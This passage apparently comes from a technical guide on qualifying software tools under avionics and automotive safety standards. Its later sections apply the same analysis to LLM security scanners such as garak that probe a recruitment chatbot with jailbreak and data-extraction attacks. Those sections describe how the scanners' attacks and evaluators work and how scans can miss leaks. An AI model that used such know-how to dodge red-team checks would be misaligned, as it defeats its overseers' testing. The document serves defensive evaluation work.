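Verifiability matters because the company writes its tests from the requirements. If a requirement is "The tool reports every `goto` statement in a C source file", an engineer can write one file with three `goto` statements, another with none, and a third where the word appears only in a comment, and note the expected result for each. The engineer then runs the tool in the installation that the project will use and compares the results with those expected. Cofer describes test cases of this kind as the evidence that TQL-5 calls for. A requirement such as "The tool finds bad code" doesn't lead to any particular test, because nobody can determine in advance what the right output would be.

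A tool can pass all these tests and still be unsuitable, because its requirements may be incomplete. Suppose the company's coding standard also forbids functions that call themselves, but nobody put that in the requirements. The checker passes every test, and the company takes credit for a rule that nobody has checked. DO-330 therefore requires validation as well as verification. Someone must review whether the requirements are complete and relevant for the credit claimed, and run the tool to see whether it meets the project's needs, including any that nobody wrote down.

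A vendor usually finishes a commercial tool before the customer has any requirements, so DO-330 splits the requirements document between them. The vendor writes requirements for the tool as built and tests it against them. The customer then adds the details and limits of its own use and does the validation. Vendors often supply kits to help with this. LDRA's contains source code and test cases for the customer to run on its own installation, along with the expected results. Authorities grant tool qualification project by project, so running the kit for one aircraft doesn't qualify the tool for the next.

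### One static analyser under two criteria

A static analyser examines source code without running it. Polyspace Code Prover, a commercial example, detects possible divisions by zero, numeric overflows, unreachable code and several other errors in C programs. Its maker, MathWorks, presents the tool in the video *Qualified Code Verification* as a way to meet the DO-178C objective that source code be accurate and consistent.

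Suppose a company is writing Level A software that divides by the airspeed. If the airspeed sensor fails and reads zero, the program could crash. The company runs an analyser to find such divisions instead of having engineers search the code for them. It keeps all its other checks, including robustness tests, which feed the program abnormal inputs. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012) explains that under DO-178C every robustness test must come from a written requirement. Here, the requirement is that the program keep using the last valid airspeed when the sensor reads zero, and the test feeds it a zero.

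This use falls under criterion 3. If the analyser misses the division, the robustness test will probably expose it. The analyser needs to be qualified at TQL-5, which means meeting 14 objectives.

The main operational requirement might be that the analyser reports every division in the project's C code whose divisor can be zero. To test whether the analyser meets it, the company writes short programs with known answers. Three contain faults: in one the divisor is always zero, in another it is zero only if the program takes a certain branch, and in the third the zero comes from a different file. A fourth program contains a division that is safe because the code checks the divisor first. If the analyser misses any of the three faults, it fails the requirement. A warning about the safe division would annoy the engineers but would not violate the requirement, which covers only missed faults.

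A manager then proposes dropping the robustness tests for zero inputs because the analyser has already ruled out division by zero. The analyser and its report haven't changed, but the company would now use the report to justify cutting tests that the analyser doesn't automate, so criterion 2 applies. At Level A, the required tool qualification level rises to TQL-4 and the number of objectives to 38. The same would happen if the programmers relied on the report to leave a safety check out of the code, because that would reduce a development process.

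An example with invented numbers illustrates what the company would lose by dropping the tests. If the analyser misses one dangerous division in 20, the tests miss one in 10, and their misses are independent, about one in 200 will get past both. Without the tests, one in 20 will get through, ten times as many. In practice, the tests are worth somewhat less than this, because complicated code is hard for both and their misses won't be fully independent.

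The manager's proposal has another problem that a higher TQL would not solve. The robustness test also checks that the program keeps using the last valid airspeed, and an analyser that looks for divisions by zero provides no evidence of that, however reliable it is. Validation of the requirements should catch this mistake, because the reviewer has to compare them with the credit claimed.

TQL-4 also depends on the vendor's records, which the vendor may not have or may not want to share. Pothon describes several options. The company can restore the tests and stay at TQL-5. It can supplement the vendor's data itself, which DO-330 allows for commercial tools. Or it can start at TQL-5 with all the tests in place and record whether they ever catch an error. If they never do, the company can use that history to support a later claim at TQL-4. This evidence has the advantage of coming from real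 use, but it takes time to collect, and a test that never finds an error may be weak.

If the software had been Level C, the manager's proposal would still fall under criterion 2, but the analyser would need only TQL-5. The company would then have to extend the requirements and their tests to cover the additional credit.

NASA's page *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* provides examples of the documents such a qualification produces. The files come from a simulated qualification of CodeHawk, an engine for static analysis tools, which contractors carried out between 2014 and 2016.

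### The drone industry's objection

Makers of unmanned aircraft have objected that DO-330 "potentially limits the use of available tools" and holds back innovation. A small drone company has reason to worry, because the cost of qualification might lead it to avoid a new analyser that could find faults its engineers overlook.

FTP1055, the Forum for Aeronautical Software's reply, argues that tools do tedious, detailed work better than people do, and that qualification only provides assurance that a tool neither introduces errors nor hides them. According to the paper, DO-330 looks "more daunting than it is" because the full set of objectives applies only at TQL-1. Most tools are TQL-5, and a typical project also uses many that need no qualification. Companies can qualify tools they built themselves, and many vendors supply qualification packages.

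The reply is convincing for tools that only check. Cofer had made a similar point five years earlier, that researchers who build formal verification tools thought the qualification requirements were much stricter than they were. He worried that regulators might tighten the requirements and discourage people from using good tools.

It is less convincing for the more ambitious uses. Cofer found that qualifying tools at TQL-1 to TQL-4 was still difficult, and that a qualified code generator "does not buy you much". Criterion 2 adds to the problem, because much of a new analyser's commercial appeal may be the tests it would make unnecessary. FTP1055 doesn't estimate what qualification costs at any level, so a small company can't use it to tell whether it could afford to meet even 14 objectives. The paper comes from a user group of the two bodies that publish DO-330, and it doesn't represent any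 regulator's policy.

The rules still let a drone maker run an unqualified analyser and fix everything the tool finds, provided that the maker keeps its existing checks and claims no credit for a clean report.

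## How automotive safety rates a tool's impact and the chance of catching its errors

In avionics, a tool needs no qualification if someone fully verifies its output. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, also takes partial checks into account. If a later step would probably catch the tool's mistakes, the company can do less to qualify the tool, or skip qualification.

The rules are in clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8, "Confidence in the use of software tools". The current edition dates from December 2018, and ISO has marked it for revision. The free sample of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* includes the clause's headings and explains how to read the standard's tables. Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook from an engineering software vendor, reproduces two of the relevant tables.

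### When the clause applies

*Software Tool Qualification According to ISO 26262* (Conrad, Sandmann and Munier, 2011) gives two conditions for when tool qualification applies: the company relies on the tool to work correctly in an activity that ISO 26262 requires, and nobody fully examines or verifies the relevant output.

Suppose a supplier writes lane-keeping software, which steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane. A test tool feeds the software simulated road positions, compares each steering command with the expected value, and reports a pass or a failure. The engineers investigate failures but not passes, so both conditions hold.

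The supplier starts by describing how it will use the tool. Bagnara (2021), in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development*, lists what the plan should contain: the tool's identity, its configuration, the use case, the environment it runs in, the qualification methods, and the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) involved. ASILs run from A to D, and D has the strictest requirements. Guo (2022), in *Renesas FuSa Support for Automotive (4)*, assumes ASIL B for a lane-keeping system that must not steer too little. The supplier's description could read:

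> With a steering tolerance of 0.5 degrees, version 4.2 of the test tool runs the unit tests for the lane-keeping software on the build server and reports whether each test passed or failed. The highest ASIL is B.

One tool can need several such descriptions. TÜV SÜD's *ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a 2013 slide deck from a testing and certification company, proposes a procedure for each use. The company looks at the inputs and outputs, works out how the output could be wrong, and considers what harm each error could do and which step in the process would catch it. The harm determines the tool impact (TI), and the chance of catching the error determines the tool error detection (TD).

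### Choosing TI1 or TI2

The company may choose TI1 only if it can argue that no malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the safety-related software or leave one undetected. Otherwise, it must choose TI2.

Few important tools will be rated TI1. TÜV SÜD assigns TI2 to every tool used to test or validate the product. The lane-keeping test tool is rated TI2 because a false pass would leave a wrong steering command undetected.

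The same product can have different ratings in different uses. Guo describes a simulator that engineers use for a quick check of an AI model before they verify it fully on the hardware, and rates this use TI1. If the simulator replaces part of the hardware testing, Guo rates it TI2. A stricter reading would give the quick check TI2 as well, because the simulator could miss a fault and leave the hardware tests to find it. The company would then count those tests as error detection under TD, and would have to show that they take place.

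### Choosing TD1, TD2 or TD3

TD expresses how confident the company is that something will prevent the malfunction or catch the wrong output. The company chooses TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 in all other cases. The definitions give no percentages, so the company has to judge which level applies.

Papers and vendors often call TD3 "low" confidence, but *Demystifying EDA Support For ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a sponsored article in Semiconductor Engineering, argues that it only means neither high nor medium. TD3 is therefore the safe choice for a company that hasn't analysed its process, while TD1 needs strong arguments and evidence.

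The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1: no possible effect** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2: all other cases** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3 it does, whatever the ASIL.

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is confusing. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, while Bagnara describes it as low. TCL1 means the company needs little confidence in the tool, either because the tool can do no harm or because the company is very confident that it would catch the tool's errors. Both good and terrible tools can be TCL1. Siemens warns customers about vendors who advertise that a tool has "achieved" a TCL, since the level depends on how the customer uses the tool.

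### The worst error decides the rating

Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* rates the company's own test tool, Reactis, one error at a time. One of the tool's uses is back-to-back testing, which runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their outputs.

If Reactis reports a difference that isn't there, the rating is TI2 and TD1, which gives TCL1. An engineer who investigates will presumably find nothing wrong. If Reactis fails to report a real difference, the rating is TI2 and TD3, which gives TCL3. Most uses of Reactis have at least one possible error rated TD3, so the vendor concludes that the tool generally needs TCL3. The bank's scanner has the same imbalance between false findings and misses.

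The analysis also covers mistakes by the user. For example, someone might switch off integer overflow detection, forget to switch it back on, and get a clean report. Reactive Systems rates this TD2. The tool can't detect whether the user left it off on purpose, but it prints the detection settings in each test report, where a reviewer can see them.

### How a later step changes the rating

The lane-keeping supplier's main worry is a false pass. If no later step would reveal one, the test tool is TD3 and therefore TCL3. The supplier could add a second comparison before each release:

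| Later step | TD | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| None | TD3 | TCL3 |
| A separately developed tool repeats the tests with the largest steering commands | TD2 | TCL2 |
| A separately developed tool repeats every test | TD1 | TCL1 |

The supplier would have to defend these ratings. The partial rerun gets only TD2 because it would miss a false pass in any test that isn't rerun.

The TD1 rating for the full rerun depends on the two tools failing independently. If both read the expected steering values from the same faulty file, they will report the same false pass. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of compilers that share a commercial component and so may share its faults.

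The later step also has to be likely to catch the particular kind of error the tool might make. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, assigns TD3 to a static analyser that might miss an out-of-bounds array access, because the other tests don't focus on that class of error. Likewise, a week of test drives wouldn't justify TD1 for the lane-keeping tool if the wrong command occurs only at a rare combination of speed and curve.

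ZVEI also rates the same code generator differently depending on how its output is checked. The generator is TD3 if there are no later checks. It is TD1 if the company fully verifies the generated code with tests, reviews and static analysis, runs a dedicated checker on it, or compares it with the output of a second generator.

A tool can also lose a good rating. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool may invalidate the argument for the TCL. If the lane-keeping supplier drops the rerun, its test tool returns to TCL3, even if the tool itself has not changed since the original analysis.

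### Four ways to qualify a tool

ISO 26262 offers four methods for tools at TCL2 and TCL3. In the table, "++" means highly recommended and "+" means recommended.

| Method | TCL3, ASIL A–B | TCL3, ASIL C–D | TCL2, ASIL A–C | TCL2, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | + | ++ | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | ++ | + | ++ |
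| Development to a safety standard | + | ++ | + | ++ in 2011 |

The TCL3 columns come from the 2018 edition, as reproduced by Ansys, and match the 2011 edition. The TCL2 columns come from the 2011 edition, as reproduced by TÜV SÜD. Siemens reports that the 2018 edition no longer highly recommends developing a tool to a safety standard at TCL2, so anyone relying on that method should check the current text.

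For TCL3 tools at ASIL C and above, and for TCL2 tools at ASIL D, the recommendations favour testing the tool directly and developing it to a safety standard. At lower ASILs, they favour examining the tool's history and the way its developer works.

According to ISO, the company chooses a single method or a suitable combination of methods and explains why its choice is enough. It should prefer the more highly recommended methods, but it can also use one that isn't in the table. Ansys's handbook is stricter and requires an ASIL D project to choose one of the two methods marked "++".

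To claim **confidence from use**, the company must show that the tool has already worked for the same purpose in a comparable environment. TÜV SÜD adds that the tool's specification must be unchanged and that there must be enough data and a systematic record of known errors. Popularity alone doesn't meet these conditions. TÜV SÜD notes that the method is hard to apply because tools change often and uses differ. The method is also less convincing for a tool that checks other software, because its users may never learn what it missed.

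**Evaluation of the development process** means assessing the vendor's process for building the tool against a suitable national or international standard. This requires an audit of the vendor, and another for new versions. Siemens argues that a process on paper doesn't guarantee that people followed it. That argument is about development to a safety standard, but it applies equally here.

**Validation** is the most direct method and the closest to what avionics requires at TQL-5. The company tests whether the tool meets its specified requirements, analyses any errors, and checks how it reacts to abnormal operating conditions. The tests have to match the intended use, and Bagnara says they must run in the user's own environment with the exact production configuration. This can be a lot of work. He estimates that a good test suite needs thousands of tests for a tool that checks C code against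 the MISRA coding rules, and tens of thousands for a compiler. His company sells such a checker, but the estimate shows why many users buy a ready-made qualification kit.

The fourth method is **development to a safety standard**. No safety standard fully applies to software tools, so the developer selects the relevant requirements from a standard such as ISO 26262 or DO-178. In 2013, TÜV SÜD knew of no automotive tool developed in full compliance with ISO 26262.

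If the lane-keeping supplier can't add the rerun, its test tool stays at TCL3. At ASIL B, good records from an earlier project could provide most of the evidence for qualifying the tool. If the supplier later uses the tool on ASIL D steering software, the TCL doesn't change, but validation becomes highly recommended and past use is weaker evidence.

### How much qualification a tool-chain analysis can avoid

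Adding a check is often cheaper than qualifying a tool, so some companies analyse all their tools together. Slotosch and colleagues did this for an automotive project with 37 tools and 136 separate uses. They modelled which files pass from one tool to another, listed the possible errors, and assigned checks to detect each error or restrictions to prevent it.

With only the checks already in place, 11 tools were at TCL2 or TCL3 and needed qualification. The team then added more checks, most of which took little effort. One was to log every call to the compiler and have someone inspect the log for wrong settings. After these changes, only one tool needed qualification, at TCL2.

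The detailed analysis took between half a day and five days per tool, with an average of two. Slotosch and colleagues compared it with a quick classification from published categories, which took an hour for 25 of the tools and left 12 to qualify. At an assumed 10 days each, qualifying those 12 would take 120 days. The detailed analysis left only one of the 25 to qualify, so it would take 60 days in total, with 50 for analysis and 10 for qualification.

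The saving is plausible, but the figure of 60 days favours the method. At the same average, analysing all 37 tools and qualifying one would take 84 days. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend on the new checks in every later release. However, qualifying a tool can take much longer than 10 days if no kit is available, which would increase the saving from the analysis. Four of the five authors worked for Validas, which developed the software for modelling the tool chain.

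Validas' *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* acknowledges that avoiding qualification isn't always cheaper. With TCL1, the company can't rely on the tool and has to check its output, which may cost more than qualification if it means reviewing code by hand.

### Checks that exist only on paper

A team under pressure has a reason to claim TD1, since writing "an engineer inspects the log" in a report takes a minute and can remove the need to qualify a tool. But the inspection itself takes time in every release, and people skip this kind of task when a deadline is near.

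Slotosch and colleagues guarded against this by showing a draft of the analysis to the developers who used the tools. The developers rejected some of the proposed checks, and the team dropped those that weren't feasible. The next version included only checks that were already part of the process, and the team added new ones only after the project had accepted them. The modelling software also rejected impossible claims, such as a later tool detecting errors from an earlier tool whose output it never receives.

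A team can also make a false claim unknowingly by copying a vendor's rating. Some vendors justify TCL1 with a workflow in which their other tools check the output. Siemens warns that even a slight difference between that workflow and the customer's will void the certification. The customer would then be relying on checks that happen only in the vendor's workflow.

Clause 11 calls for a report on the tool impact (TI) and tool error detection (TD) ratings and, if the tool needs qualification, a second report on how the company qualified it. Bagnara's outline of the process ends with a confirmation review by an independent party. ZVEI recommends enough detail for a reader to follow and justify the tool confidence level (TCL), but warns against both very detailed analysis and a rough overview.

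For the lane-keeping tool, an assessor could reasonably ask for:

- the written argument that the rerun would reveal a false pass
- the work instruction that requires a rerun before each release
- the dated results for the release under assessment
- the result of a trial in which someone planted a wrong steering command that the first tool had passed

The trial matters most for a TD1 claim. The other documents can show that the rerun took place, but they don't show that it can catch a false pass.

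### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, a specification for AI in safety-related vehicle functions. Its contents list includes a short clause, clause 15, on confidence in AI development frameworks and in the tools used to develop AI models. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800* explains that the principles of ISO 26262's clause 11 also apply to these frameworks and tools, so companies still classify their tools and qualify those at TCL2 or TCL3.

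Validas expects that tools that train a model will often be TCL1, provided that robust, independent checks of the trained model exist. Tools that verify the model are typically TCL3, because an error in them can hide a defect in the model.

Guo gives an example in which more testing improves the rating. With 500 test images, a training tool is rated TD3, because so few images might not reveal a bad model. With many more, Guo considers TD1 possible. This is too optimistic if only the number of images changes. Another 50,000 daytime photographs wouldn't reveal that a model fails at night, and the company still has to trust the tool that scores the results.

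ISO/PAS 8800 is less helpful when the tool itself uses AI. ISO's catalogue page (2024) states that the document gives no specific guidelines for such tools. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026) says that clause 15 covers both traditional and AI-based tools, but that upcoming standards such as ISO 22440 still need to consolidate it. ISO's description of its own document should take precedence, so a company that uses a language model as a test tool will find little specific guidance in it.

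### The automotive and avionics schemes compared

The two schemes can give very different results for the same tool. The table uses the most critical software in each industry, although Level A and ASIL D are not equivalent.

| Tool and use | Avionics, Level A | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
|---|---|---|
| Code generator whose output the company fully verifies | No qualification | TCL1, no qualification |
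| Code generator whose output nobody verifies | TQL-1 | TCL3 |
| Static analyser, with later tests that would very probably catch its misses | TQL-5 | TCL1, no qualification |
| The same analyser, after the company uses its results to justify dropping those tests | TQL-4 | TCL3 |

In ISO 26262, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) influences the choice of qualification methods but not the tool confidence level (TCL), whereas in avionics the software's criticality helps set the tool's level.

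Avionics standards also distinguish tools that can insert an error from tools that can only miss one, while ISO 26262 puts both in TI2. At ASIL D, ISO 26262 therefore recommends the same methods for the unverified code generator and the analyser without later tests. In avionics, the code generator has to meet twice as many objectives as the analyser.

The avionics rules consider whether someone verifies a tool's output and whether the company drops other checks, so Slotosch and colleagues go slightly too far in saying that the avionics classification doesn't depend on whether another step could detect the tool's errors. But the avionics rules give no credit for a later step that would *probably* catch the analyser's misses, while under ISO 26262 that step can remove the need for qualification.

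The automotive scheme lets a company avoid qualifying a tool if its later checks are good enough, but it relies heavily on the company's own judgement of how good they are. If two suppliers ran the same later tests, one could rate them TD1 and the other TD2, and only the supplier that chose TD2 would have to qualify its analyser.

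## Finding out how a scanner can be wrong

Reactive Systems rated its test tool by going through the tool's possible errors. To rate an LLM scanner the same way, a company has to compile its own list of possible errors from the scanner's documentation, published studies and trial runs. Each entry should state what goes wrong, how it changes the report and what sign would reveal it.

Errors can come from the test harness (the code that sends prompts and collects replies), the probes or the evaluator. The recruitment company should look hardest for errors that make the reported rate too low, because those can produce a false pass against its 5% limit.

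### Faults in the test harness

Suppose the recruitment assistant's server is overloaded and answers every prompt with "Too many requests". An evaluator that searches for phone numbers finds none and returns 0, so the fault lowers the ASR. garak's MitigationBypass rule returns a hit whenever it finds no stock refusal, so the same message would raise the ASR. Neither label shows whether the attack works, because the assistant never answered it.

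garak can handle such a failure if its connector, the component that talks to the target, recognises it. The connector then returns no text, and garak counts the output as unscoreable and leaves it out of the total. If this happens to every reply, garak's report shows 0/0. But an error message that arrives as an ordinary chat reply goes to the evaluator like any other text.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the report | Sign |
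|---|---|---|
| The target refuses connections, or the login expires | A low ASR may come from very few attempts | Far fewer scored attempts than planned |
| Error messages arrive as normal replies | The ASR goes up or down, depending on the evaluator | The same short reply to many different prompts |
| A length limit cuts replies off | The evaluator misses anything disclosed after the cut | Many replies of similar length that end mid-sentence |
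| The scanner reads only part of the application's output | Leaks in the rest never reach the evaluator | The logged reply differs from what a user sees |
| The scanner tests the bare model or an old build | The result describes a different system | Replies show no knowledge of the application's data |
| The model that should write the attacks declines to | The target faces weak attacks or none | Refusals on the attacker's side of the transcript |
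| A script counts crashed tests as passes | Untested cases look safe | The pass count includes attempts with an error status |

Length limits are easy to overlook. By default, garak's basic connector asks for at most 150 tokens, or roughly 110 English words. The recruitment assistant could use that many words to greet the supposed recruiter and describe the vacancy before reaching the phone numbers. garak's connector for OpenAI-compatible services has the same default limit, and it also has a default list of characters that make the model stop writing. The list includes "#", which marks headings in Markdown, a format many chatbots use, so a reply could end just before its first heading.

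The scanner can also receive a complete reply but check only part of it. When garak tests an application over the web, the user specifies which field of the response contains the text. If the recruitment assistant returns its chat message in one field and a set of candidate profiles in another, a scanner that reads only the message will pass a reply that displays five strangers' contact details. garak can also remove the text between two markers, for example to discard a model's reasoning. If the application's users can see that reasoning, the scanner can miss problems in it.

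The problem in the last row of the table occurs in Strands Agents. When an attack crashes, its status is "errored", but its separate `passed` field is always true. The documentation warns programmers to read the status instead. If a company's own script relied on `passed`, an expired login could make every attack crash and the script would still report a perfect score.

A better design reports missing evidence as a separate result. NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator, a tool that produces a report card on an AI skill before publication, gives the verdict "INCOMPLETE" if a required scanner produced no trustworthy evidence. The recruitment company could apply the same rule to its test record, whichever scanner it uses.

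### Probes that are old, too few or aimed at something else

One of garak's probes prompts the target for a Windows 10 product key. If the recruitment assistant refuses, the scan records another pass, but the company learns nothing about whether the assistant would disclose applicants' data.

Irrelevant passes do the most damage when someone averages them with relevant results. If 16 of 100 extraction prompts succeed, the success rate is 16%. Adding 300 irrelevant prompts that all fail lowers the rate to 4%, which is below the company's limit. By default, garak prevents this by giving a group of probes the score of its worst member, but a company that averages the results itself loses this protection. Garak's guide recommends against averages because they hide too much.

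| What goes wrong | Effect on the report | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The probes test a different harm | Passes accumulate that have no bearing on the claim | No prompt asks for the data named in the claim |
| Developers have already trained models to refuse these prompts | The ASR is too low for newer attacks | The prompts are older than the model, and every recent model passes |
| There are too few prompts | A zero may be luck | A small number of distinct prompts, even if there are many replies |
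| Default settings leave probes out | Whole types of attack are missing | The log lists fewer probes than the test plan |
| The prompts are all in English | Failures in other languages go unseen | The log lacks languages that users write in |
| The prompts ask for something harmless | The ASR is too high | Findings that break no rule |
| The report pools all replies | A few leaks per prompt look like a low overall rate | Many prompts with at least one success |

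The choice of probes can matter more than anything else in the scan. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval on the same four models. Each scanner has its own set of jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model ignore its restrictions. The reported jailbreak ASR against Cohere's Command R was 73% with garak, 57% with Giskard, 51% with CyberSecEval and 8% with PyRIT. The evaluators' estimated margins of error were no larger than about 17 percentage points, so they can't explain the gap between 73% and 8%. A company with a limit of 10% would have passed Command R only if it used PyRIT.

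Default settings can narrow the coverage further. Some of garak's probes are inactive by default, and a user who names a group of probes gets only the active ones. Probes that can generate any number of prompts have a default target of at most 256. Some probes have additional evaluators besides the main one, but garak runs them only if the user switches them on. These defaults are reasonable for a quick scan. Garak can display a caution that the run may not be thorough, but a sentence copied into a test record won't include that caution.

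Even with a perfect evaluator, a small scan proves little. If none of 12 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The recruitment company would need at least 59 independent attempts without a success to support its 5% limit. Replies to the same prompt aren't fully independent, so five replies to each of 12 prompts are weaker evidence than one reply to each of 60 prompts.

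The confidence interval that garak prints next to an ASR doesn't show how uncertain a clean result is. garak calculates the interval by bootstrapping, drawing many random samples from the observed labels and computing the ASR of each. If every label is 0, every sample has an ASR of 0. Unless garak also corrects for evaluator errors, the interval then runs from 0% to 0%, whether the scan had 30 replies or 3,000.

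Prompts can also make a system look worse than it is. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and not violate it in two. Yet the earlier study had reported that over 80% of attacks in this category succeeded on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A compliance team can catch this problem by reading the scanner's findings.

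Pooling is harder to notice because the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the recruitment company sends 100 prompts, collects five replies to each, and finds that 20 prompts each produce one leak. The pooled ASR is 20 out of 500, or 4%, which meets the limit even though one prompt in five leaked someone's data. garak now also prints hit@k, the estimated share of prompts for which the attack succeeds in at least one of *k* replies. Here, hit@5 would be 20%. The company has to specify in its claim which rate the 5% limit applies to.

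Fixed probes can also understate the risk because real attackers adapt to a system's defences.

garak's *FAQ* says that the scanner's results don't have scientific validity. It explains that the scores have no common scale, so a 90% pass rate on one probe can't be compared with 90% on another. The same page refers auditors to the full log, which contains most of the signs in the table.

### Hand-labelled replies from four scanners

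The best evidence about scanner error concerns the evaluator. Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand to check the four scanners' evaluators, and found errors in all four. The error rate in detecting successful attacks was as high as 37%, though that was garak's worst result and not typical. PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on language models as evaluators, were the most reliable.

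The labelled set left out replies whose outcome was ambiguous. This made the labels more trustworthy but also made the test easier than a real scan, where the evaluator must label every reply.

Brokman and colleagues also explained several individual errors. In one, a garak prompt told the model to adopt a persona and begin its answer with the persona's name and a colon. The model adopted the persona but left out the colon, so the evaluator, which searched for the exact text, recorded a pass.

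In another case, PyRIT's model-based evaluator scored a reply that refused the request in its first part and fulfilled it in its second. The evaluator's written explanation correctly described the second part as providing the information, but the evaluator misapplied its instructions by treating any refusal as a failed attack.

Both errors were misses. The study's numbers are too old to apply to today's tools, but they led the researchers to propose minimum accuracy thresholds for evaluators.

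### Two evaluators on the same garak replies

In March 2026, Erez and colleagues published a larger study of garak alone. They ran version 0.13.2 in 25 attack categories against three models: Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category in each scan, and collected about 23,000 prompt-reply pairs. They set the models to give nearly the same reply each time.

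garak's built-in evaluators, 82% of which are rule-based, labelled all the replies. The researchers then had a language model, Grok 4.1, label the same replies using general instructions on what counts as a successful attack. They calculated how often the two disagreed in each category.

The disagreement exceeded 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category. The prompts and replies were identical, so the differences must have come from the evaluators.

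To find out which evaluator was wrong when they disagreed, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 categories above the 5% threshold without seeing the earlier labels. They treated its labels as correct and counted how often each evaluator matched them. The built-in evaluators had an average accuracy of 72%, and Grok 4.1 had 89%.

The averages hide very large differences:

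| Category | What the attack attempts | Built-in evaluator | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | To make the model support false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | To obtain malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | To draw the model into controversial subjects | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay | To make the model reproduce memorised text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| **Mean of 22 categories** | | **72.4%** | **89.3%** |

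An evaluator that guessed at random would be right about half the time, so random mistakes can't explain an accuracy of 2.0%. The built-in evaluator for Misleading almost always disagreed with GPT-5.2, which suggests that the two were applying different definitions of success. When this happens, the reported ASR is close to 100% minus the rate that GPT-5.2 would report. If GPT-5.2 found that 5% of attacks succeeded, the built-in evaluator would report between 93% and 97%. If GPT-5.2 found 95%, the built-in evaluator would report between 3% and 7%, and a highly vulnerable model would appear to resist nearly all attacks.

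The published accuracies don't show which of these happened, which limits the study's value for compliance claims. An accuracy of 20.7% for MalwareGen is a good reason not to trust the evaluator, but the table of accuracies doesn't give the evaluator's sensitivity.

The built-in evaluators did better than Grok 4.1 in four categories. Two of the differences were small, but the gaps were 9.0 percentage points for Leak Replay and 7.5 for TAP. Both evaluators did badly on Topic. Erez and colleagues suggest that when this happens, the attack's definition of success may be ambiguous, and the probe may need to be refined or removed. If a company's own staff couldn't agree on what counts as a success, replacing the evaluator wouldn't help.

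Replacing a poor evaluator costs little. Using Grok 4.1 in every category added $5.25 to a scan that otherwise cost about $15. Replacing only the few worst evaluators added $0.15 and raised average accuracy from 72% to 81.9%. The best result, 89.9%, came from replacing 17 of the 22 evaluators. That 89.9% is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose which evaluators to replace using the same replies on which they measured the improvement.

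### The reported ±33%

According to the study's abstract, ASRs can vary "by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator". Despite the ± sign, this figure is not a margin of error like the one in an opinion poll.

For each category, the researchers drew a bar extending above and below the ASR according to Grok 4.1 by the share of replies on which Grok 4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed. If the ASR was 50% and the two models disagreed on 20% of replies, the bar ran from 30% to 70%.

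A statistical confidence interval describes the uncertainty from testing only a sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The bars have no confidence level and don't shrink in this way. Two evaluators that disagree on a fifth of replies would still disagree on about a fifth with ten times as many prompts.

The bars are better understood as limits on how far apart the two ASRs can be. Suppose that, out of $N$ replies, $a$ count as successes only for the first evaluator and $b$ only for the second. Then

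$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{a+b}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_1 - \mathrm{ASR}_2 = \frac{a-b}{N}$$

so the difference between the ASRs can't exceed the disagreement. If the evaluators disagree on 30 of 100 replies and all the disagreements go the same way, the ASRs differ by 30 percentage points. If 15 go each way, the ASRs are identical, even though the evaluators disagree on almost a third of the replies. Two scanners that report the same ASR may therefore have found quite different failures.

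The figure of 33 is also hard to match with the detailed results. Grok 4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 on 59.5% of the Topic replies, which would give a bar of 40.5 points in each direction. The bars come from comparing two language models, so they don't cover the built-in evaluators that garak uses by default. The same calculation for the Misleading evaluator, which is built in, would give 98 points.

A company can use the method to find the categories in which its ASR depends most on the choice of evaluator, but it shouldn't add "±33%" to its own scan result.

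### How far to trust the accuracy figures

All the accuracies depend on GPT-5.2 being right. To check this, one of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand, and GPT-5.2 matched 93% of the labels. Ten of its 14 errors were false positives, seven of them in the Encoding and ANSI Escape categories. The other four were misses, three of them in Topic.

This is respectable agreement, and mistakes at that rate couldn't make a good evaluator appear only 2% accurate. But the 93% comes from a sample of 200, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 96%. The sample also averages only about eight replies for each of the 25 categories, too few to confirm any single evaluator's accuracy. The 9-point gap for Leak Replay, for example, might change with human labels.

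A single person's labels also can't show where people would disagree, which matters for a category like Topic. And GPT-5.2 may share some of Grok 4.1's mistakes, which would make Grok 4.1 look better than it is.

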